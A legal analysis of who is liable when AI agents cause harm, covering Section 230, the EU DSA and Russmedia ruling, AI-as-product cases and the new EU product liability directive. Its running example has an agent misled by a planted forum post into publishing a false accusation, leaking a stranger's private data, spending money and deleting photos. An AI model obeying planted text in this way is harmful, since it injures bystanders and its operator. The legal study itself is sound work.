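Section 230 is a 1996 US statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". To use this defense, a host must show that it runs an interactive computer service, that the victim is suing it as a publisher or speaker, and that someone else provided the information.

Moltbook runs such a service. Someone who sues the host over a comment is also normally treating it as the publisher, because the complaint is that the host failed to block, edit or remove the comment. When an agent posts, it is difficult to decide who provided the post.

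Congress was reacting to two New York cases that together left online services less exposed to liability if they moderated nothing. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court compared a service that didn't review its content to a bookshop, which is liable for a defamatory book only if it knew or had reason to know what was in it. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a state court treated a service that moderated its message boards as a publisher, which has greater liability.

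Section 230 continues to protect a host after someone complains. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a person who was never identified posted advertisements for T-shirts that mocked the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's home phone number. Zeran received abusive calls and complained repeatedly to AOL, but new advertisements kept appearing. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his claim even though AOL knew about the posts. Zeran was in much the same position as the accused person in the running example.

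A host protected by Section 230 may still have to pay for a long lawsuit. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, refused to hear an early appeal by Meta. The court treated Section 230 as a defence to liability, not as immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*.

### Who provided an agent's post

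Section 230 defines an information content provider as any "person or entity" at least partly responsible for creating or developing the information, as quoted in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026). The statute doesn't define "entity", but the word fits poorly with a program that isn't a legal person. No court appears to have decided who counts as the provider of information that a visiting agent posts.

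The simplest answer is that the operator provided the agent's text. The definition requires only partial responsibility, and the operator doesn't need to have read the text. The operator chose the agent, wrote its instructions and connected it to the forum. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. If the operator provided the text, the host has the same protection as it would for a comment typed by a person. Moltbook's terms support this conclusion by making users "solely responsible" for their agents, although a contract can't settle who created a text.

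A victim could object that an operator who was asleep, and who neither wanted nor foresaw the accusation, isn't responsible for it in any ordinary sense. If nobody else is responsible either, the accusation has no other provider, and the host loses its protection even though it did nothing.

The host is unlikely to lose Section 230 protection, because it needs only one content provider other than itself. Whoever planted the instructions helped bring about the accusation. The company whose model composed the sentences is also an entity, and an article in Reason describes a chatbot such as ChatGPT as the provider of its own answers. Section 230 could therefore protect the forum but not the company that made the model.

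Even without Section 230, the victim would have to prove defamation, including fault. A host that had never seen the comment would have a good defence until somebody complained. Its position would be roughly that of CompuServe, which won a defamation case in 1991 because it neither knew nor had reason to know of the statements at issue.

The host's position changes if it also supplies the model. If one of Meta's Muse agents posted an accusation on Moltbook, Meta could hardly describe the words as another company's information. In a related dispute, the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in January 2026 over sexual images of her that its chatbot Grok had allegedly made and that spread on X, Elon Musk's social network (Bloomberg Law, *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026). In July the parties were still arguing over which court should hear the case (Mealey's, *Federal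 Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images*, 2026).

### When the host helps to create the post

A host can also lose its protection by helping to develop the content. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), about a website that matched people looking for shared housing. The site made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to filter the listings. The Ninth Circuit held that a website helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially" to what makes the content unlawful. The compulsory questions met that test. An open box for additional comments did not, even though some users wrote discriminatory things in it. (Roommates.com won in the end, because the court later decided that housing discrimination law doesn't cover the choice of a flatmate.)

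In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal district court in northern California, applied this test to AI output in *Bouck v. Meta*. Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had led the plaintiffs to a fraud involving Chinese penny stocks, in which they lost money. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates text and images for advertisers. A Reuters journalist had tested the tool with a line about earning 10% a week, and it had added sentences, including a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg held that Section 230 doesn't protect a company that generates part of the fraud.

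The judge in *Bouck* dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, on the same day. The plaintiffs there complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread similar advertisements. In *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, law professor Goldman (2026) suggests that *Bouck* could be read to mean that Section 230 covers text a model repeats word for word but not new text it creates.

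*Bouck* is a weak precedent, though. Seeborg was deciding only whether the allegations were sufficient, and in June he dismissed the case on another ground. If Meta had helped to create the false statements, the suit was in substance about securities fraud, and a federal statute bars such suits under state law. Goldman has seen other cases in which the argument that gets a plaintiff past Section 230 also defeats the claim. The securities statute wouldn't bar a defamation suit.

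Other courts have also hesitated to dismiss cases over AI output early. Lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson see a growing reluctance to apply Section 230 at the dismissal stage (*Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230*, 2026). In July 2026, a Delaware judge postponed several novel questions in a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over statements by Google's AI. One concerned his allegation that Google had deliberately built in a bias against him, which he said he had learned from the chatbot (Claims Journal, 2026). Both *Bouck* and the Starbuck case are about a company's own AI, not about visitors.

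Moltbook's host supplies some of the visiting agents' instructions but doesn't write their posts. Changes to those instructions have sharply raised or lowered the number of posts. Under *Roommates*, this influence matters only if it contributes to what makes a post unlawful. A general instruction to check the forum and comment is closer to the open text box in that case than to the compulsory questions. An instruction to name people who treated the agent badly, or to share stories about the owner's contacts, would put the host at much greater risk of liability.

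A host could lose Section 230 protection for an automatic digest that repeats an accusation in new words, or for a file it compiles about a person from many agents' posts. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a court refused this protection to the data broker LiveRamp because the company was partly responsible for creating the dossiers it sold.

### Design and recommendations

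Some plaintiffs avoid Section 230 by suing over a service's design. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) followed a crash that killed three young men when their car left the road at more than 100 miles per hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displays the user's speed. The parents of two of the men argued that Snap had encouraged reckless driving, since many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because Snap could have designed a safer product without editing or removing anything a user had posted.

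The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court went further in April 2026. It let the state sue Meta over Instagram features that allegedly addict young people, reasoning that the harm comes from the design, not the content, according to Mealey's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026). On Goldman's Technology & Marketing Law Blog, *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) says the ruling severely limits Section 230 in Massachusetts, or perhaps eliminates it. Meta asked the US Supreme Court in August to take the case, as MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026) reported, and filed another petition over a similar suit in Nevada.

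These cases are little help with a false accusation, which harms its target only through its content. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ruling on recommendations, could help more. A ten-year-old girl had died after attempting a choking "challenge" from a video that TikTok's algorithm had put in her feed. The Supreme Court had recently held that a platform's choices about what to display can be its own expression under the First Amendment. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, reasoned that recommendations are therefore TikTok's own speech, and that Section 230 protects a service only against liability for other people's speech.

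Other appeals courts disagree. The Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred a suit by a girl who blamed Facebook for radicalising the man who killed her father in the 2015 Charleston church shooting. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting*. In April 2026 some Ninth Circuit judges endorsed the reasoning of *Anderson* in a suit over violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar, according to AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, but the circuit's reading of Section 230, which protects platforms, still stood. The plaintiffs then asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

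If other courts adopted the reasoning of *Anderson*, a forum that pushed an agent's accusation to the top of its front page might have to defend that choice as its own. The law review article *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice* warns of a new "moderator's dilemma", the problem that Congress meant to solve in 1996. A host that is liable for everything it selects has reason either to stop selecting or to remove far more than necessary.

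### The hosting exemption in the EU

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a host isn't liable for illegal content that a user stores with it if the host doesn't know of the content and, for damages claims, isn't aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the content or block access. The rule applies to services offered in the EU, wherever the company is based.

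The DSA raises a question similar to the one in American law. Its liability exemption covers information provided by a "recipient of the service", which means a natural or legal person who uses the service. An agent is neither, so the exemption applies only if the operator counts as the recipient. A court would probably see it that way, since the operator registers the agent and accepts the terms.

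A host loses the exemption if it takes an active role that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that eBay would take such a role if it helped sellers promote their offers or present them better. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the court held that automatically indexing videos and recommending them to viewers wasn't enough. Ranking agents' posts by votes shouldn't be enough either.

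The exemption also doesn't apply when the user acts under the host's "authority or control", so a host that runs its own agents on its forum can't rely on it for those agents' posts. A victim could try the same argument against Moltbook over visiting agents, because they fetch instructions from its server every half-hour. But the agents' operators can edit or ignore those instructions, and the files that researchers have described contain no instructions to accuse anyone. A court would probably require that the host controlled the act that caused the harm.

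Under the DSA, every host must offer an easy electronic way to report illegal content. A notice should give the content's exact location, explain why it is illegal, and normally include the sender's name and email address. The notice gives the host knowledge of the illegal content if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The host must then decide carefully and without undue delay, and tell the sender the outcome. According to guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, summarised in Mondaq's *Layered approach needed for compliance*, the host shouldn't ask for personal data beyond what the DSA lists. This limit matters to someone trying to get private data off the internet.

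Losing the exemption doesn't by itself make a host liable. The victim still needs a claim under national law, or a claim for loss caused by the host's breach of its DSA duties. The DSA gives the second kind of claim only to people who use the service, which might include someone who just reads the forum.

### Personal data after *Russmedia*

In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a host can sometimes be liable despite the exemption. An unidentified person had posted an advertisement on Publi24, a Romanian classifieds site owned by Russmedia, that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. It included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court found for Russmedia because it was merely a host. A higher court then asked the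 Court of Justice for guidance.

Under the older understanding, Russmedia had done everything right. But the Court held that it was a controller under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), meaning that it helped to determine why and how the data would be processed. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), a press release on the ruling, sets out what follows for an online marketplace:

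- Before publication, it must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life.
- It must check whether the advertiser is the person concerned. If not, it must refuse to publish unless that person has explicitly consented or another exception applies.
- It must take security measures against the copying of such advertisements to other sites.
- It can't rely on the hosting exemption to avoid these duties.

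The Court gave several reasons for treating Russmedia as a controller. Russmedia's terms allowed it to copy, modify and pass on users' content for its own purposes, it organised how advertisements appeared, and it let people post them anonymously. *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (Woods, 2025) points out that many other services have similar features and that the Court seems to present the reasons as alternatives. It also notes that the exemption still covers unlawful content when the claim isn't about data protection.

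Commentators disagree about how far the judgment reaches. Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) distinguishes a narrow reading that covers only intentionally harmful sexual content, a middle reading that covers online marketplaces, and a broad reading that covers hosts in general. Daphne Keller, a Stanford scholar and former Google lawyer, takes the broad view and has suggested that the Court might have "casually dismantled 80% of the DSA". She fears that victims will repackage defamation claims as data protection claims to avoid the exemption.

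A recipe site could argue that it had no reason to expect sensitive data. Tech Policy Press' *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia’s Reach in European Courts* considers this argument less promising for social media, where people constantly post about themselves and each other. The argument is even less promising for a forum whose users include AI agents with access to their owners' email.

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Praxisfolgen des Russmedia-Urteils* (2026) gives the most detailed official answer so far. The commissioner, whose office supervises Facebook, Instagram and YouTube within Germany, thinks the judgment can apply to social media companies that spread personal content in their own interest. Ranking content for profit usually shows such an interest, and a broad licence to use the content can also show it. These companies must remove unlawful data after a complaint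 and look for recognisably identical copies, a duty the commissioner calls "notice and sweep". For accounts used purely for business, they may have to check identities and screen for sensitive data in advance.

For private accounts, the commissioner generally rejects advance screening because it would delay and discourage lawful speech. That reason is weaker on an agent forum, where the operator may never have read the delayed comment. A court could accept advance screening there more easily, though none appears to have faced the question. The commissioner's paper doesn't bind courts. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had paused a case about copies of a false quotation on Facebook to wait for *Russmedia*, and the court's decision will carry more weight than the paper.

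### Google's summaries and a host's own agents

On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results. A search for a publisher's name and a German word for a scam had produced an overview describing the publisher as known for dubious business practices and linking it to unrelated companies. A second search six days later produced a similar overview. The first source that both overviews cited didn't mention the publisher, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026).

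German law had long treated search engines as indirect contributors to other people's wrongs, liable only after notice of an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to extend this rule to Google's AI overviews because they presented answers in their own words and structure and contained claims found in none of the sources. The court also reasoned that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the cited websites had never made those claims. Google had introduced the system and alone controlled its algorithms, so the court treated the overviews as Google's own statements.

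Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that an overview reads as a complete answer, and that the feature would be of little use if users had to check every sentence. It ordered Google not to repeat most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order is preliminary and awards no damages, and Google has said it will appeal, according to Security Management.

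Other German courts have reached similar results. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm ruling can be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice. The Hamburg case is the most similar to one involving an agent forum, because it concerned a false statement by Grok, which answers users publicly on X.

This reasoning fits a host's own agents well. If Meta ran an agent on Moltbook that answered questions or summarised discussions, Meta would control the system and its model would compose the words. With a visiting agent, the operator chooses the model and writes the instructions, and the host stores the result. The victim can also sue the operator, whose agent made the statement. If the operator is anonymous, the victim has no one else to sue in practice, but the same is true when a human user posts anonymously, and German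 courts did not treat hosts as the authors of anonymous posts for that reason.

### Faults other than publishing

A host may also be careless in ways that have little to do with what it publishes. Moltbook's exposed database, which let anyone post as another person's agent, is the clearest example. A claim that a company failed to protect its access keys doesn't treat the company as a publisher, so Section 230 should not bar it. The claimant still has to prove that the leak caused a loss. In the EU, the GDPR requires appropriate security, and the Court of Justice has accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. These security claims don't help the claimant in the running example, because the operator's own agent wrote the posts.

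It is harder to sue a platform in the United States over weak registration checks. In *Doe v. MySpace* (2008), a girl lied about her age to join the site, and a man she met through it assaulted her. The Fifth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claim that MySpace should have had better safety measures, because the complaint was really about the messages MySpace had let them exchange. Moltbook could use the same argument against a victim who says it should have verified owners' legal names. In Europe, by contrast, anonymous posting was one of the facts that counted against Russmedia.

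The planted post is the host's only connection with the $3,000 purchase and the deleted photos. In the United States, Section 230 is an obstacle to a claim that the host should have removed the post, because a stranger wrote it. The victim would have a better claim that the design was at fault, because the host invited agents to read strangers' text every half-hour without separating it from trusted instructions. *Lemmon* offers some support for this claim, but Snap's filter was dangerous regardless of what other users posted, whereas Moltbook's feed does harm only when someone posts an attack in it. The argument about design and security would be much stronger if an intruder changed the instruction file on Moltbook's own server.

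The victim would also have to show that the host owed a duty of care. American law generally doesn't require a company to protect people from third parties without a special relationship. In *Bouck*, Seeborg held that the plaintiffs didn't need to show such a relationship because Meta had allegedly done more than "sit idle". A host that writes agents' checklists has likewise done more than provide space. The victim would still need evidence that a particular precaution would have stopped this attack, and researchers haven't measured that.

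*Bouck* is also a warning to hosts that use automated moderation. Meta argued that it didn't know about the fraud because its review of advertisements was automated. Seeborg found this argument "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use the software. Tushnet objects that this penalises a company for automated review when having no review would have been safer. Goldman thinks the question of when a machine "knows" something deserved more careful treatment. The same question arises under the DSA, where a host's exemption depends on its knowledge, though a host doesn't lose the exemption merely by looking for illegal content in good faith.

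People who sue a host for ignoring their complaints usually lose in the United States, as Zeran did. According to Mealey's *High Court Distributes Petition For Conference In CDA Violations Suit Against X* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Twitter from federal claims and some product liability claims over child sexual abuse images that stayed on the site. The court let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that Twitter had made such images too hard to report. A host therefore takes more risk by making complaints hard to submit than by ignoring the ones it receives.

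### The accusation and the private data

In the United States, the person accused on the forum probably has no claim against the host, even after complaining to it. Section 230 protects hosts from liability for content supplied by "another" provider, which here could be the operator, the model provider or whoever wrote the planted post. The host's checklist contributed nothing to the accusation. Even a judgment against the operator might not get the comment removed. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that Section 230 prevented a court from ordering Yelp to delete reviews, even though a lawyer had won a defamation case against a former client over them. The accused person's best hope is that the host removes the comment voluntarily or the operator deletes it.

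The stranger whose private data appeared is in the same position, because Section 230 has no general exception for privacy. The Take It Down Act of 2025 may help if the data is an intimate image published without the person's consent. It requires platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the Act, so the victim can't sue under it.

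In the EU, the exemption normally protects the host against a defamation claim until the accused person reports the comment, which they should do at once. A bare denial may not be enough to end that protection, since a false accusation can look just like a true one and a forum can't check it against sources as Google could. German courts require the host to forward a specific complaint to the author and to remove the statement if the author doesn't respond. The host would therefore have to remove an agent's comment if the agent's operator ignored the message. The accused person could also bring a data protection claim, and the Hamburg commissioner would extend "notice and sweep" to serious defamation, which would help on a forum where other agents may already have repeated the accusation.

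The stranger has the strongest case against the host, but its strength depends on what the agent posted. A medical letter contains sensitive data, so on a broad reading of *Russmedia* the host should have had measures to catch it before publication. A bank account number can also do damage if published, but it isn't legally sensitive data, so the host's duty to act would probably begin with the complaint. If the host and the operator are both controllers and both responsible for the damage, the stranger can collect the full amount from either under the GDPR. A host that paid in full would then have to recover the operator's share.

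## Liability of model providers and harness developers under existing law

No court appears to have ordered a model provider or a harness developer to compensate a stranger for what an agent did, even though the provider usually has more money than the operator and the provider's system composed the words or chose the command that did the damage. American victims have to rely on product liability rules that judges developed for cars and drugs. EU rules that expressly cover software will apply from 9 December 2026, but in the running example they would mainly help the friend whose photos the agent deleted.

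### What a victim has to prove in the United States

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law and is often strict. Many states, including California and Florida, extend it to bystanders, which matters because the friend, the accused person and the stranger never used the agent.

The usual claim is that the product's design was defective. Many states use the reasonable-alternative-design test, which the American Law Institute set out in its 1998 *Restatement* on product liability. The victim must show that the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a different design at reasonable cost, and that the product wasn't reasonably safe without it. Other states require a product to be as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, a standard that Florida's Supreme Court adopted in 2015. California accepts either kind of proof. Once a victim there shows that the design caused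 the harm, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

The alternative-design test suits a claim against a harness developer fairly well. OpenClaw's standard set-up deliberately runs commands without asking for approval. A victim could propose an approval prompt before any permanent deletion, since some competing agents already ask before they edit files or run commands. The developer would reply that an agent that stops to ask isn't much use when it runs unattended overnight. Limiting the prompt to deletions and large payments would answer much of that objection.

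An alternative model is harder to describe. The victim would need an expert to show that different training, available when the provider released the model, would have stopped this attack without making the model much less useful. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, two agents running on the same model reacted differently to the same request, which illustrates the difficulty.

A victim can also claim that the maker failed to warn of a danger, but must then show that a proper warning would have prevented the harm. This is difficult if the user ignored the existing warnings or already knew the risk. OpenClaw tells operators to assume that the model can be manipulated, so the friend would struggle to show that a stronger warning would have made this operator more careful.

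### *Garcia* and the question of whether AI is a product

In the most detailed American ruling on AI as a product, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of Megan Garcia's claims over the death of her son. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots imitate real and fictional people. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with one of them. Garcia sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google.

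Courts generally don't treat ideas, images or words as products. Judges had rejected product liability claims over a violent video game and *Dungeons & Dragons* books for that reason, and had split on whether social media platforms are products. The Florida court treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks and characters with human mannerisms, but not where they concerned the ideas the characters expressed. One precedent was a Florida ruling that Lyft's app was a product, in a case where the app had allegedly distracted a driver who then hit someone.

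Under this distinction, a missing approval prompt or an unrestricted delete command looks like a defect in the app. The false accusation is harder to classify because it does harm only through its words. But the harm in *Garcia* also came through words, and the court accepted that the conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". The accused person could similarly argue that the design was defective because it let an agent publish statements about named people without review.

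The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The court let them rely on their users' right to receive speech but wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. It also found that the defendants could owe a duty of care without a special relationship with Setzer, because they had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they could control by releasing the app. A victim could make a similar argument against a provider that sells a model for use in agents and knows that planted text can mislead the model.

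Garcia's allegations never went to trial. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the deal, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies disclosed no details, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

Lawyers disagree about how much the order decided. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* calls it a sign of a "significant shift in judicial thinking", while a law-firm article on Mondaq says the question of whether Character AI is a product remained open. The cautious reading seems better, because the court had to assume Garcia's allegations were true. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early rulings like this one may give plaintiffs "false hope".

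### Later cases on AI as a product

Courts are still deciding liability in suits against OpenAI. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to the National Law Review. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that the families' dispute with the company was still going on at the start of December.

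A related federal suit involves harm to someone other than the user. It alleges that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and then himself. In April 2026 Judge Seeborg, who also decided *Bouck*, refused to dismiss or pause the suit in favour of the state cases, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling was procedural and didn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

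OpenAI denies liability in three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It asked a Florida federal court to dismiss them, arguing that ChatGPT can't count as a product, much less a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A pending federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products.

A victim can sometimes win without proving that an AI agent is a product, because negligence claims don't require one. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. The court had been unwilling to extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

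### Losses that are only financial

U.S. tort law usually doesn't compensate a purely financial loss, meaning one without injury to a person or damage to property other than the product itself. The Supreme Court applied this economic-loss rule in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), where defective ship turbines had damaged only themselves. The Court reasoned that buyers can protect themselves by contract, and that liability for every financial loss would have no clear limit.

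The rule is a serious obstacle to recovering the $3,000 from the model provider, because the operator lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. A contract claim avoids the rule but is subject to the provider's $240 cap. The car rental firms that lost their bookings data in the PocketOS incident could face the same problem if they sued the maker of the coding agent. California's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to negligence in 2019, when it denied compensation to businesses that had lost customers because of a large gas leak but had suffered no property damage.

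The economic-loss rule may bar the friend's claim if a court treats the deleted photos as information rather than property. If the court treats them as property, the rule doesn't apply, because the photos are separate from the defective product.

### Makers of components

A company that supplies a sound component isn't normally liable for a defective finished product. A tyre maker, for example, isn't normally liable when a car's brakes fail. In *Garcia*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained that a component maker can be held liable if the victim shows that the component was itself defective, or that the maker substantially participated in integrating it into the finished product and the integration made the product defective.

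The court in *Garcia* applied the rule to Google, which neither made nor distributed the Character.AI app. The plaintiff alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app couldn't have existed without the computing power Google provided. The court held that this was enough for the claim to continue, though Google would not have supplied a component if the app had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. The court distinguished an earlier case in which a supplier had designed car seats with the car maker, which was not enough to count as substantial participation in integration.

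A provider that sells the same model to every customer has a stronger defense than Google had. It doesn't help an OpenClaw operator choose tools or permissions, and it may not know which harness is calling the model. The victim would have to prove that the model itself was defective because it followed planted instructions too readily.

OpenAI faces more liability risk than other providers because it employs Steinberger, who makes OpenClaw's main technical decisions, and is a major donor to the foundation. Neither fact proves that OpenAI helped integrate its models into the harness. A victim would want evidence of what OpenAI's staff designed and whether that work caused the defect.

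The component rule leaves a gap when the danger comes from combining components. Reed and colleagues point out that a risk can arise from how several companies' technologies interact, even if no single company's decision created it. A model that sometimes follows bad instructions may be acceptable in a chat window, and a harness that runs commands without asking may be acceptable with a perfectly reliable model. If neither part is defective on its own, the victim has to argue that the finished agent was defective, and the operator may have assembled it.

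Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting the app maker. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help with it, and routine services available to everyone don't count. The claim would rarely succeed against a provider that learned of the operator's agent only after the harm.

### Changes and misuse by other people

A manufacturer can argue that someone changed the product after sale or used it in a way nobody could foresee. Operators do change their agents by writing personality files, installing skills and switching off safeguards. If the operator had disabled a confirmation step that would have saved the photos, the harness developer would have a strong defence. Connecting the agent to a mailbox and a forum would not support the same defence, because the product is made for that use.

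A provider of downloadable weights has another form of this defence, since someone may have retrained the model to remove its resistance to harmful requests before the operator installed it. The victim would then need to establish which version was running and whether the original would have behaved better.

Whoever planted the post also misused the agent. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in the Florida State University litigation, OpenAI argued that it couldn't have foreseen the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. A provider could make the same argument about the forum attacker, but it would be weaker because planted-text attacks are a well-known risk of the product, and a provider can train against such attacks without knowing this attacker's plans. In California, AB 316 also bars the provider from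 arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

### Developers who give their software away

Strict product liability applies to those who sell or otherwise distribute products commercially, which normally excludes a hobbyist who posts code for anyone to copy. The OpenClaw Foundation has paid staff and a wide user base, but it charges nothing for the program, so a court would probably hesitate to treat it like a manufacturer.

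Negligence law has no such limit. The friend could argue that the foundation carelessly released software that deletes files without asking, and the MIT licence wouldn't block the claim because the friend never accepted it. The foundation would argue that it owed the friend no duty of care. American courts have heard few suits by strangers against authors of free software.

Individual contributors have more protection. The victim would have to connect one contributor's code to the deletion. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 also generally protects unpaid volunteers of a non-profit from claims of ordinary negligence if they were acting within their responsibilities. It doesn't protect the non-profit or cover gross negligence.

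### Defamation suits against model makers

Defamation is the more natural claim for the person accused on the forum. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT invented an allegation that Mark Walters, a radio host with no part in the case, had embezzled money from the group. The journalist soon found that the allegation was false and never published it.

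In Walters v. OpenAI, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT's responses included warnings about its limits and OpenAI's terms included warnings about errors. The court also found that Walters had suffered no damage and hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone met the stricter test that applied to him as a public figure.

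The accused person in the running example has a better case on some of these points. Many people may read a comment on a public forum, and they don't see the provider's warnings first. Readers may believe the comment even if they know an agent wrote it, particularly if other agents repeat it. Fault would still be hard to prove, since the provider can show that it trained the model to avoid false statements and that nobody at the company saw this one. The provider would also argue that it only returned text to the operator's harness, which published it.

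In a later suit that has gone further, Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. In July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams allowed the case to proceed (*Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, Claims Journal, 2026). She wrote that the dispute opened "a new frontier for defamation law", but she decided the motion under ordinary precedents and deferred his claim of a built-in bias. Starbuck had dropped an earlier suit against Meta before any ruling on these issues.

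*Starbuck* concerns a series of statements by a company's own chatbot and an alleged bias in its design. In the running example, a stranger's text triggered a single accusation, which makes it much harder to show that the provider knew anything or intended harm.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU has had strict product liability since 1985, but the old directive left it unclear whether software was a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes clear that it is, whether people install it, use it through the cloud or subscribe to it as a service. The software's developer counts as a manufacturer, and the preamble specifically includes providers of AI systems. Information as such isn't a product, but a commercial model that answers calls from a harness probably qualifies as software, even though the operator never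 receives a copy.

The directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A model already on sale by that date stays under the 1985 rules, which don't mention lost data. If the provider substantially modifies the model through an update, the law then treats it as a new product. Smaller updates don't have this effect, so a victim may first have to find out which version the agent was using and when it changed.

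Each country also has to turn the directive into national law, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline. A directive doesn't by itself give one private party a claim against another, so in a country that misses the deadline, a victim would have to rely on older national law. Judges must read that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. The victim might also have a claim against the state for the delay.

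### Who counts as the manufacturer

Suppose volunteers wrote the harness, a company supplies the model for a fee, and a stranger wrote one of the skills. The directive has different consequences for each of them:

- **The harness developer** is probably exempt. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, and supply by a non-profit is normally non-commercial. The exemption ends if the developer charges a price or collects personal data for purposes other than improving security, compatibility or interoperability.
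- **The model provider** is the manufacturer of its own product if it supplies the model commercially. Releasing the weights for free doesn't necessarily change this, because a company can give a product away as part of its business.
- **The skill's author** is exempt if the skill is a hobbyist's open-source work. A company that publishes a free skill to bring agents to its service is acting commercially.
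- **The operator** isn't liable as a manufacturer for private use. A business that substantially modifies an agent and then supplies it to customers is.

The skill raises a further problem because it may consist only of written instructions. A defendant would argue that these are information, which the directive excludes. A victim would reply that an agent carries out the instructions much as a computer runs a program. Which view prevails could matter to Moltbook, whose own skill contains instructions on what agents should fetch and do.

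Unlike the OpenClaw Foundation, a commercial harness maker would be liable for a defective model that it built into its product or authorised others to connect. The European Parliament and Council specify that merely making a connection technically possible, or recommending certain brands, doesn't count as consent. If the operator chose the model freely, the victim could still sue the model provider, because the model is a product in its own right. If the harness maker and the model provider were both liable, the victim could collect the full amount from either.

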